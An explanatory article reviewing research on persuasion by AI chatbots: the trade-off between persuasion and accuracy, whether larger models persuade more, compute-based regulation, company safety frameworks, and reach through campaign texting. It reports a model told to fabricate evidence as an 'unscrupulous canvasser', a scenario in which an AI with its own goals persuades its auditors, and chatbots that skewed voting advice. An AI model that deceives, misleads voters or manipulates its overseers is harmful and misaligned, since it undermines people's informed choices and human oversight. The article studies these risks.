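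One plausible reason is that a model uses the best-documented facts first and has to rely on less familiar ones when it needs more. The information prompt may add to this by calling for facts the person is unlikely to know and for specific studies, both of which a language model can easily get wrong. The prompt also includes no explicit instruction to be accurate.

Combining the most persuasive options lowers accuracy further. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that should be most persuasive, given the language model, prompt, training and personalization. These conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average condition. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead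 of one.

### Not every gain in persuasion costs accuracy

A commentator for Science Media Centre Spain says that asking a chatbot to be more persuasive risks making it less accurate, and calls this an important trade-off. In several cases in the UK study, chatbots became more persuasive but less accurate, while in some others both persuasiveness and accuracy improved.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
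|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: March 2025 instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model added to Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward model added to proprietary models (experiment 3) | +0.80 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Qwen1.5-72B: Alibaba's post-training instead of the researchers' | +2.4 | +8.7 |
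| Ten times the compute (chat-tuned models) | +1.83 | +5.02 |

Accuracy fell most between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so the cause is unknown, but the newer version made about three times as many claims under the same prompts. The loss of accuracy from the reward model was small by comparison. In experiment 3, the reward model made the proprietary models slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy.

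Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate but not reliably more persuasive. Most of those conversations came from GPT-4o. In experiment 1, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% of Llama3-405B's, so the Llama models may have acquired some of GPT-4o's accuracy by imitating it.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence against a general trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Alibaba's version of Qwen1.5-72B was both more persuasive and more accurate than the researchers' version of the same model. Larger chat-tuned models also did better on both measures. Only 40% of claims by the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, were accurate, compared with 71% for Qwen1.5-14B. Accuracy rose little beyond that, reaching 74% for Llama3-405B, with about a hundred times the compute of Qwen1.5-14B.

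Among the proprietary models, size does not predict accuracy. In experiment 2, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate, compared with 71% for the chat-tuned Llama3.1-8B and 83% for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. GPT-4.5 scored higher in experiment 3, but it trailed the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 10 percentage points in experiment 2 and 8 in experiment 3. Even without the information prompt, GPT-4.5 made almost three times as many claims as that version of GPT-4o. Whatever post-training led it to make so many claims may also have lowered its accuracy, but the experiments can't confirm this.

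### Does falsehood persuade, or only come along?

The most persuasive conditions may contain more false claims because false claims persuade well, or only because a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation, that inaccuracy is a by-product, based on two results.

In experiment 2, some participants talked with Llama3.1-405B prompted to act as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and to make up evidence whenever a lie would persuade better than the truth. Its share of accurate claims was 2.51 percentage points lower than with the ordinary information prompt (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 4.29 points lower). Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.74 points lower to 0.28 points higher).

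This is a weaker test of lying than it sounds, because the model's rated accuracy barely fell, from about 75% of claims under the ordinary prompt to about 73%. Models in experiment 2 made about nine claims per conversation when they had the information prompt, so a drop of 2.5 percentage points means roughly one additional false claim in every four conversations. A change that small is unlikely to have a visible effect on opinions. The model may have ignored the instruction to lie, or the rater may have missed plausible false claims. The prompt for lying also left out much of the information prompt's advice, such as focusing on new facts. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* includes the line that AIs are equally persuasive when they tell the truth or lie, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

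For the second result, the researchers compared all the conditions in each dataset and estimated how the average change in opinion depended on the total number of claims and on the number of inaccurate ones. In experiment 3, the estimate was

$$\text{change in opinion} = a + 0.31 \times \text{all claims} - 0.30 \times \text{inaccurate claims},$$

where $a$ is a constant. An accurate claim appears only in the first term and goes with an increase of 0.31 points. An inaccurate claim appears in both terms, so it goes with an increase of 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 points, or practically nothing.

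With the total number of claims held constant, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion in any of the four datasets. The coefficient on inaccurate claims was clearly negative in the first conversation of experiment 1, probably because the smallest models were both the least accurate and the least persuasive. In the second conversation and in experiment 2, it could not be distinguished from zero.

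A coefficient of zero would mean that a false claim persuades exactly as well as a true one. The experiment 2 estimate is compatible with this, and only experiment 3 gives some reason to think that false claims did worse. Even there, the researchers did not assign inaccurate claims at random, which makes the result hard to interpret. For example, with the information prompt, Grok-3 made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, as many as GPT-4.5, plus 13 more inaccurate ones, and was 3.7 points less persuasive. The errors may have made it less persuasive, or Grok-3 may simply argue less well.

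False claims could also make a model more persuasive indirectly. If making more claims is more persuasive and listeners can't tell which are true, a model that doesn't have to be accurate can keep making claims after it runs out of good evidence. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without a strict accuracy requirement, and let the number of claims vary.

### When truth has an advantage

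Researchers can test the effect of falsehood more directly by using questions with known answers and deciding whether the model argues for something true or false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own view. When people were already confident of the truth, a model arguing for a falsehood was relatively less persuasive. True claims had an advantage in conversations but not when people received only a hint, which suggests that people notice a weak case when they can question it.

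The persuasive advantage of arguing for the truth protects people least where they most need it, since they tend to ask an AI model about things they are unsure of. In one of the experiments, this advantage was also smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones. Similarly, in the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over paid human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers.

Both experiments used questions with a correct answer. On a political issue, a model can use false claims to support a position that also has good arguments for it. Knowing a few facts about rail funding may not help someone spot an invented figure about it, so the advantage for truth could be smaller on political issues.

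### More errors on the right

In the election study, Lin and colleagues checked thousands of statements by their chatbots and found most of them accurate. But in the US, Canada and Poland alike, chatbots arguing for the candidate on the political right made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other candidate, even though the instructions told the chatbots to stay truthful.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that *Nature* published with the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what the models learned. If a model's training text contains more well-documented arguments for one side, the model will have fewer true facts to use when it argues for the other, and may use inaccurate claims instead.

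The study did not test this explanation, and there are others. The models may have repeated inaccurate statements by the candidates or their supporters. The sources that fact-checkers rely on could also lean to one side. With only one pair of candidates per country, the results can't separate the effect of a candidate being on the right from the effect of the individual candidate, such as Donald Trump.

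The extra errors did not obviously make the chatbots less persuasive. In Canada, the chatbot arguing for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre shifted voting intentions about as much as the one arguing for Mark Carney.

### Persuading with accurate claims only

A model can persuade while being mostly accurate. With the information prompt in experiment 3, 84% of the claims made by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were accurate, and it was still 1.85 points more persuasive than with the other prompts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) notes that earlier checks in this line of research found that little of what the models told people was false.

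*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model instructed to remain truthful still changed people's beliefs. The effect shrank but did not disappear when people had first read a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party. The model's instructions were the same in both cases, so its persuasiveness depended partly on whether people believed it was truthful.

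The election study shows that telling a model to be truthful does not guarantee accuracy. Giving the model a search tool to look up claims before making them might help more. The UK study did not compare models with and without search, so it can't show whether checking claims would make a model less persuasive. Checking could slow the model down and reduce the number of claims it makes. It could also supply more true facts than the model can recall on its own, in which case accuracy and persuasion might rise together.

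How greater persuasiveness affects accuracy probably depends on which position the model has to defend. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, true claims might be easier to argue for because more and better evidence supports them. But models can easily produce apparent facts for either side, which could cancel this advantage. As the paper's title indicates, models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so better evidence on the other side is not always enough to protect them.

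On most political issues, both sides can cite some true facts, so accuracy is a weak constraint. David Rand, a senior author of both the UK and the election study, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A model that defends high-speed rail by citing only its benefits could score 100 on every claim. The ratings in the UK study would not detect this, because they apply to each claim separately.

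## Whether bigger models are more dangerous persuaders

The worry that bigger models will be more dangerous persuaders rests on three premises:

1. Models become more persuasive as they get larger.
2. The gain from size is large compared with the gain from other methods, such as better prompts.
3. Only a few companies and states control the largest models.

If all three are true, the ability to change people's minds will end up in a few hands. The argument also depends on the rarely stated assumption that a model which persuades better in conversation has more influence in the world.

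### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for the chat-tuned models but is much less certain for the models people worry about, which are the ones companies post-train themselves.

The second premise holds only for someone who starts with a very small model. Near the frontier, ten times the compute adds about 1.6 points. That is less than the information prompt adds (2.3 points) and less than half the gap between OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4o (3.5 points). Anyone can change a prompt, but very few organisations could afford to train a model that large.

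The third premise is mistaken because people can use a frontier model without controlling it. These models are expensive to train but cheap to use. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of running the model at about $0.05 per conversation. Meta has also published the weights (the trained parameters) of Llama3-405B, so anyone with enough hardware can run a model that did about as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

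Developers still decide what positions their models will argue for. In their 2026 study of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give the suppliers of persuasive AI a great deal of influence even if every campaign had equal access to it. That influence doesn't depend on how much persuasiveness increases with model size, because a developer whose model is a mediocre persuader could still tilt a debate if enough people used it.

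### The best case for the worry

Larger models are better at following instructions, which a model must do before it can persuade anyone. In the single-message study, this advantage disappeared once models could write coherently and stay on topic. But writing a 200-word message is easy. A campaign might want a model to remember what a voter said last month, stick to approved material and choose the right moment to ask for a donation. Larger models could keep improving at these tasks long after they have stopped improving at short messages. The UK conversations had at most ten turns, so they would not have shown this.

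Stronger models may also gain more from every new technique, as GPT-4.5 did from the information prompt. If so, size and technique increase each other's effect, and the owner of the largest model benefits most from both.

Evidence from newer models goes against a general rule that bigger models are more dangerous persuaders. In their 2026 comparison of frontier models, Chen and colleagues reused the exact information prompt from the UK study. The table shows how much each model shifted the share of people taking its side, in percentage points.

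| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The estimates have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so the smaller differences could be chance. But GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt (12.7 against 17.1) in the first experiment, where the estimates are more precise. One possible reason for GPT-5's results is that, with the plain prompt, it often urged people to do something concrete, such as calling a representative. Conversations with more of these appeals had larger changes in opinion, whereas citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, so the appeals may not have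 caused the larger changes.

Small gains can still matter when a campaign reaches millions of people. An extra 1.6 points on a baseline of 10.6 is a 15% increase in persuasion. If votes rose in proportion, a campaign that would otherwise win over 100,000 voters would win over 115,000, and the extra 15,000 votes can decide a close election.

In other cases only a few people need persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI system with harmful goals of its own could persuade the people whose job is to audit it. Such a system would already be in contact with its auditors, so how well it persuades matters far more than how many people it can reach. Experiments in which paid volunteers discuss transport policy are weak evidence of how a trained auditor would respond, so the UK study gives little reason to be more or less worried about more capable models in this scenario.

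### Concentration and spread

Once size is no longer the main concern, one remaining risk is that a developer with better post-training gains a persuasive advantage that nobody else can copy. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that such advantages exist, and outsiders cannot easily detect them when both versions have the same name.

The other risk is that anyone who wants a persuasive model can get one. In experiment 2, a reward model made Llama3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can ignore any limits its developer sets. Hackenburg said in the study's press release that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

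That sentence needs qualifying. OpenAI already had a much more persuasive version of GPT-4o than the one the small model matched. The reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations with participants. Although the small model would fit on a laptop, the whole system the researchers tested would not, and it still depended on OpenAI.

The cost of collecting the conversations is a further obstacle. According to Chen and colleagues, it costs about $2.39 to get one person on Prolific to talk with a chatbot, so a dataset of that size would cost roughly $135,000. A political party or a foreign intelligence service could easily afford that, though a lone extremist would struggle to. These obstacles also only have to be overcome once, because if somebody trained a reward model and published it, everyone else could use it for free.

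The small model could probably be made more persuasive. In the UK study, the reward model chose only among replies written under the same prompt, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing among replies written under different prompts would work better.

Measures against one of these risks can worsen the other. Publishing a model's weights, instead of keeping the model on the developer's servers, stops the developer from deciding who may use it and for what, but also removes the developer's safeguards.

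### Rules that count training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and its developer then has to assess and reduce such risks. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk, on other grounds. The code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks they have to assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

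This threshold is at best a rough guide to how persuasive a model is. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen1.5-72B was trained with about an eighth of the threshold compute and Llama3-405B with 3.6 times the threshold, yet both had an effect of 8.7 points. However, the two most persuasive models in the UK study, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, are above the threshold if the outside estimates are right.

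A compute threshold therefore works moderately well against concentration, since it picks out the companies most likely to have an advantage. But it does not show when that advantage grows, because a model's persuasiveness can jump with any update after the model crosses the threshold. Regulators would have to ask for new tests after major changes in post-training.

The compute threshold does very little to stop persuasive models from spreading. Training Llama3.1-8B used about a thirteenth of the threshold compute, and training it further to persuade adds almost nothing to that total. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover a great many models that nobody uses for politics.

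Rules about how people use a model avoid this problem. Regardless of model size, the AI Act also bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, and it classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate using accurate facts, which is much of what the experiments tested. Rules about use are also difficult to enforce against an anonymous operator with a laptop.

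### What the companies' frameworks cover

AI companies also publish their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI included persuasion as one of four risk categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

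Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model, which rated political persuasion as a medium risk mainly because people judged the model's messages to be persuasive. Earlier research has found that such judgements are a poor guide to whether a message changes anyone's opinion. Randomised experiments measure changes in opinion directly, but they take thousands of participants and weeks of work, which makes them hard to run before every release.

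The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three categories, which no longer include persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through measures including its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thinks OpenAI may now see persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

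*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework again for cybersecurity reasons. OpenAI's 1 September 2026 announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 update.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, based on what a model can do rather than its compute. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion.

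OpenAI's approach is defensible because the same persuasive model can talk people out of a conspiracy theory or into one, and the harm depends on how someone uses it. But restrictions on customers don't apply to people who run open models, or to a developer that might use its own chatbot to favour a party or a policy.

### What lasts and what people do

Even a very persuasive conversation may have little effect on politics if people forget it or never act on it. In the UK study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found a similar figure in their US experiments. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees was about 13 percentage points higher than in the control group immediately after participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 5 points higher five weeks later. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher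 arguing for the same policy faded at almost the same rate, so fading is not unique to AI.

In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14% of the effect was left after five to ten months. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only 1% would be left after five months and about 0.01% after ten. The comparison mixes different models and participants, and the late estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that most of the fading happens early and a small part of the effect lasts. A campaign that talks to voters in the final week would therefore keep much more of its effect until election day than one that talks to them months earlier.

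Changing people's opinions on a 100-point scale is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects for such a short chat. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect on signatures. With so few combinations, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.5.

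The information prompt changed opinions the most but was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures. It added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mostly among people who did not.

All the measurements of how persuasiveness grows with model size use opinions, which weakens the argument that larger models are more dangerous persuaders. If the models that change opinions best are not the best at getting people to act, a larger model's advantage in changing opinions may not produce more signatures, donations or votes. Size could also matter more for action than for opinion. These experiments can't show which is true, because they did not compare how models of different sizes with the same post-training affected what people did.

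### Getting people to talk

Participants in the experiments were paid to talk about politics, but a real campaign first has to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues build on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Most research on AI persuasion measures only whether people accept a message they have already received.

To estimate the cost of both steps, the researchers advertised political conversations with a chatbot on Meta's platforms and compared the results with video ads on YouTube. They assumed that each chatbot conversation would have the full lasting effect from their survey experiment, a 5-point increase in the share of supporters. For the unpaid Meta ads, this gives

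$$\frac{\$3.68 \text{ per conversation}}{0.05 \text{ new supporters per conversation}} \approx \$74 \text{ per new supporter.}$$

| Method | Cost of reaching people | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per new supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video ad | $50 per 1,000 views | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta ad, unpaid conversation | $3.68 per conversation | 5 | $74 |
| Meta ad, $1 for taking part | $2.64 per conversation | 5 | $53 |
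| Recruitment through Prolific | $2.39 per conversation | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than video ads almost entirely because of an assumption about how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in the real world, where people aren't told to pay attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and applied no reduction to the chatbot. With 14%, a new supporter would cost only about $7 through video ads. With the same reduction for the chatbot, the cheapest conversations would cost about $340 per new supporter. The researchers acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot's effect, since people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

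A more persuasive model would change this comparison much less. If newer chatbots had a 50% larger lasting effect, the cost through Prolific would fall from $48 to $32.

Reaching enough people is the bigger problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta ad, only 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters. Conversations with all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active US users would produce 5,500. These estimates count people who say in a survey that they support a policy, not actual votes.

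### Texting voters in 2026

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections have tried starting conversations by text message instead. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Marty Santalucia of the Democratic firm Vector Political says the firm has sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents. That is about 1.2% of the texts. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had back-and-forth conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7%.

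Santalucia says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply remain in the conversation for at least an hour. An hour of texting can include long breaks, so this is hard to compare with nine minutes in a survey. The people who reply are also self-selected. Some may already support the candidate, and others may mainly be curious about the chatbot.

Vector trains its agents in deep canvassing, the strategy that did worst in the UK study. This may still be a sensible choice, because participants wrote the most messages with it, and a voter, unlike a paid participant, can stop replying at any time. Besides any persuasion, Parsi's campaign gets the transcripts and a score for each voter, and human volunteers can follow up.

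The agents have less freedom than the models in the experiments. The vendor Convos.ai restricts its agent to campaign material, and Vector has a second AI model check each answer. Both measures should reduce errors, but they probably also limit how many facts an agent can use.

None of this shows whether the texts change votes, and the campaigns' own figures cover replies, not opinions. In principle, a campaign could run a simple field experiment by texting a random half of its list and later surveying both halves, including the people who never replied. But so few people reply that even a large effect on them would be tiny when averaged over the whole list, and the experiment would need a very large sample to detect it.

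### Reach, effect and persistence

A simple formula helps to compare reach with model quality:

$$\text{total influence} = \text{people reached} \times \text{immediate effect} \times \text{share that persists.}$$

The result is the total opinion points across everyone reached. The examples below are invented, but the first row uses Vector's number of conversations and rounded effects from the UK study.

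| Campaign | People reached | Immediate effect | Left after a month | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frontier model | 35,000 | 10 points | 40% | 140,000 |
| Model with ten times the compute | 35,000 | 11.6 points | 40% | 162,400 |
| Most persuasive setup in the UK study | 35,000 | 15.9 points | 40% | 222,600 |
| Much weaker model, four times as many texts | 140,000 | 6 points | 40% | 336,000 |

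Using a model ten times larger increases total influence by 16%. The campaign could get the same increase by raising its reply rate from about 1.2% to 1.4%. The weaker model in the last row has less than 40% of the best setup's effect, but it has more total influence because it reaches four times as many people.

If their effects last equally long, a less persuasive model has a larger total effect than a more persuasive one whenever its advantage in reach is proportionally larger than the other's advantage in effect per person. In the UK study, the best setup was about three times as persuasive as the weakest among models that can hold a decent conversation. Reach can differ a hundredfold or more, so it will usually determine which model has the larger effect in mass persuasion.

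How long the effects last can also change which format is best. After a month, GPT-4o's conversation in experiment 1 had an effect of 3.2 points and its static message had an effect of 3.0. At these rates, 35,000 conversations would produce a total effect of 112,000 points, while a written message that 200,000 people read carefully would produce 600,000. Getting people to read carefully is also difficult, but they don't have to reply as they would in a conversation.

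Model quality matters more when reach is not a limit, as when two campaigns talk to the same voters or an actor wants to persuade one minister or judge. If a smaller model moves voters 10 points one way, a larger one moves them 11.6 points the other way, and the effects simply add up, opinion shifts 1.6 points toward the larger model's side. The formula also treats reach and effect as independent, which they may not be. The smallest model in the UK study had an unusually high dropout rate, so a model that converses poorly can lose part of its audience as well as being less persuasive.

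### The chatbots people already use

Developers of popular chatbots don't need to text people to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, cites a survey from before the May 2026 UK local elections in which one in seven voters were open to asking a chatbot how to vote and nearly 5% had already done so. In an electorate of 10 million, 5% is 500,000 people, about 14 times as many as Vector's texts drew into conversation. In the Netherlands, one in ten people planned to use a chatbot for voting advice before the October 2025 election.

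*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages that people sent to chatbots and found that 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, while 13.0% asked for help with writing. The UK results may not apply to these conversations, because the models in the UK study were instructed to persuade. But someone who asks a chatbot a question has already given it their attention, which campaigns find hard to get.

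A chatbot can also influence voters without any such instruction. According to Erikson, the Dutch data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of 15 parties far too often. Even a very small effect can add up when a chatbot has many users. If a chatbot with 500,000 users shifts each of them by one point, and 40% of that shift remains after a month, its total influence is 200,000 points, more than the texting campaign achieves with an ordinary frontier model.

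Campaigns are also trying to influence what chatbots tell voters, and they don't need to own a model of any size to do so. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a tool that shows candidates what chatbots tell people about them. One candidate for a transport board in the Denver area found that chatbots did not recognise his race as an election, so he got profiles for himself and his opponents on the reference site Ballotpedia. Consultants advise other candidates to improve the information about them on Wikipedia and Reddit.

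The companies that run the most popular chatbots have a much more direct influence. Several of them also train the largest models, but the danger comes mainly from the number of people who rely on the same few systems. Brazil's electoral court responded in March 2026 by banning chatbots from giving voting advice. Erikson thinks this goes too far, because chatbots can help people who would never read a party's programme, and proposes independent audits of the advice instead. Such audits could detect a slant in a model of any size, provided that the auditors repeat them whenever the company changes the model.
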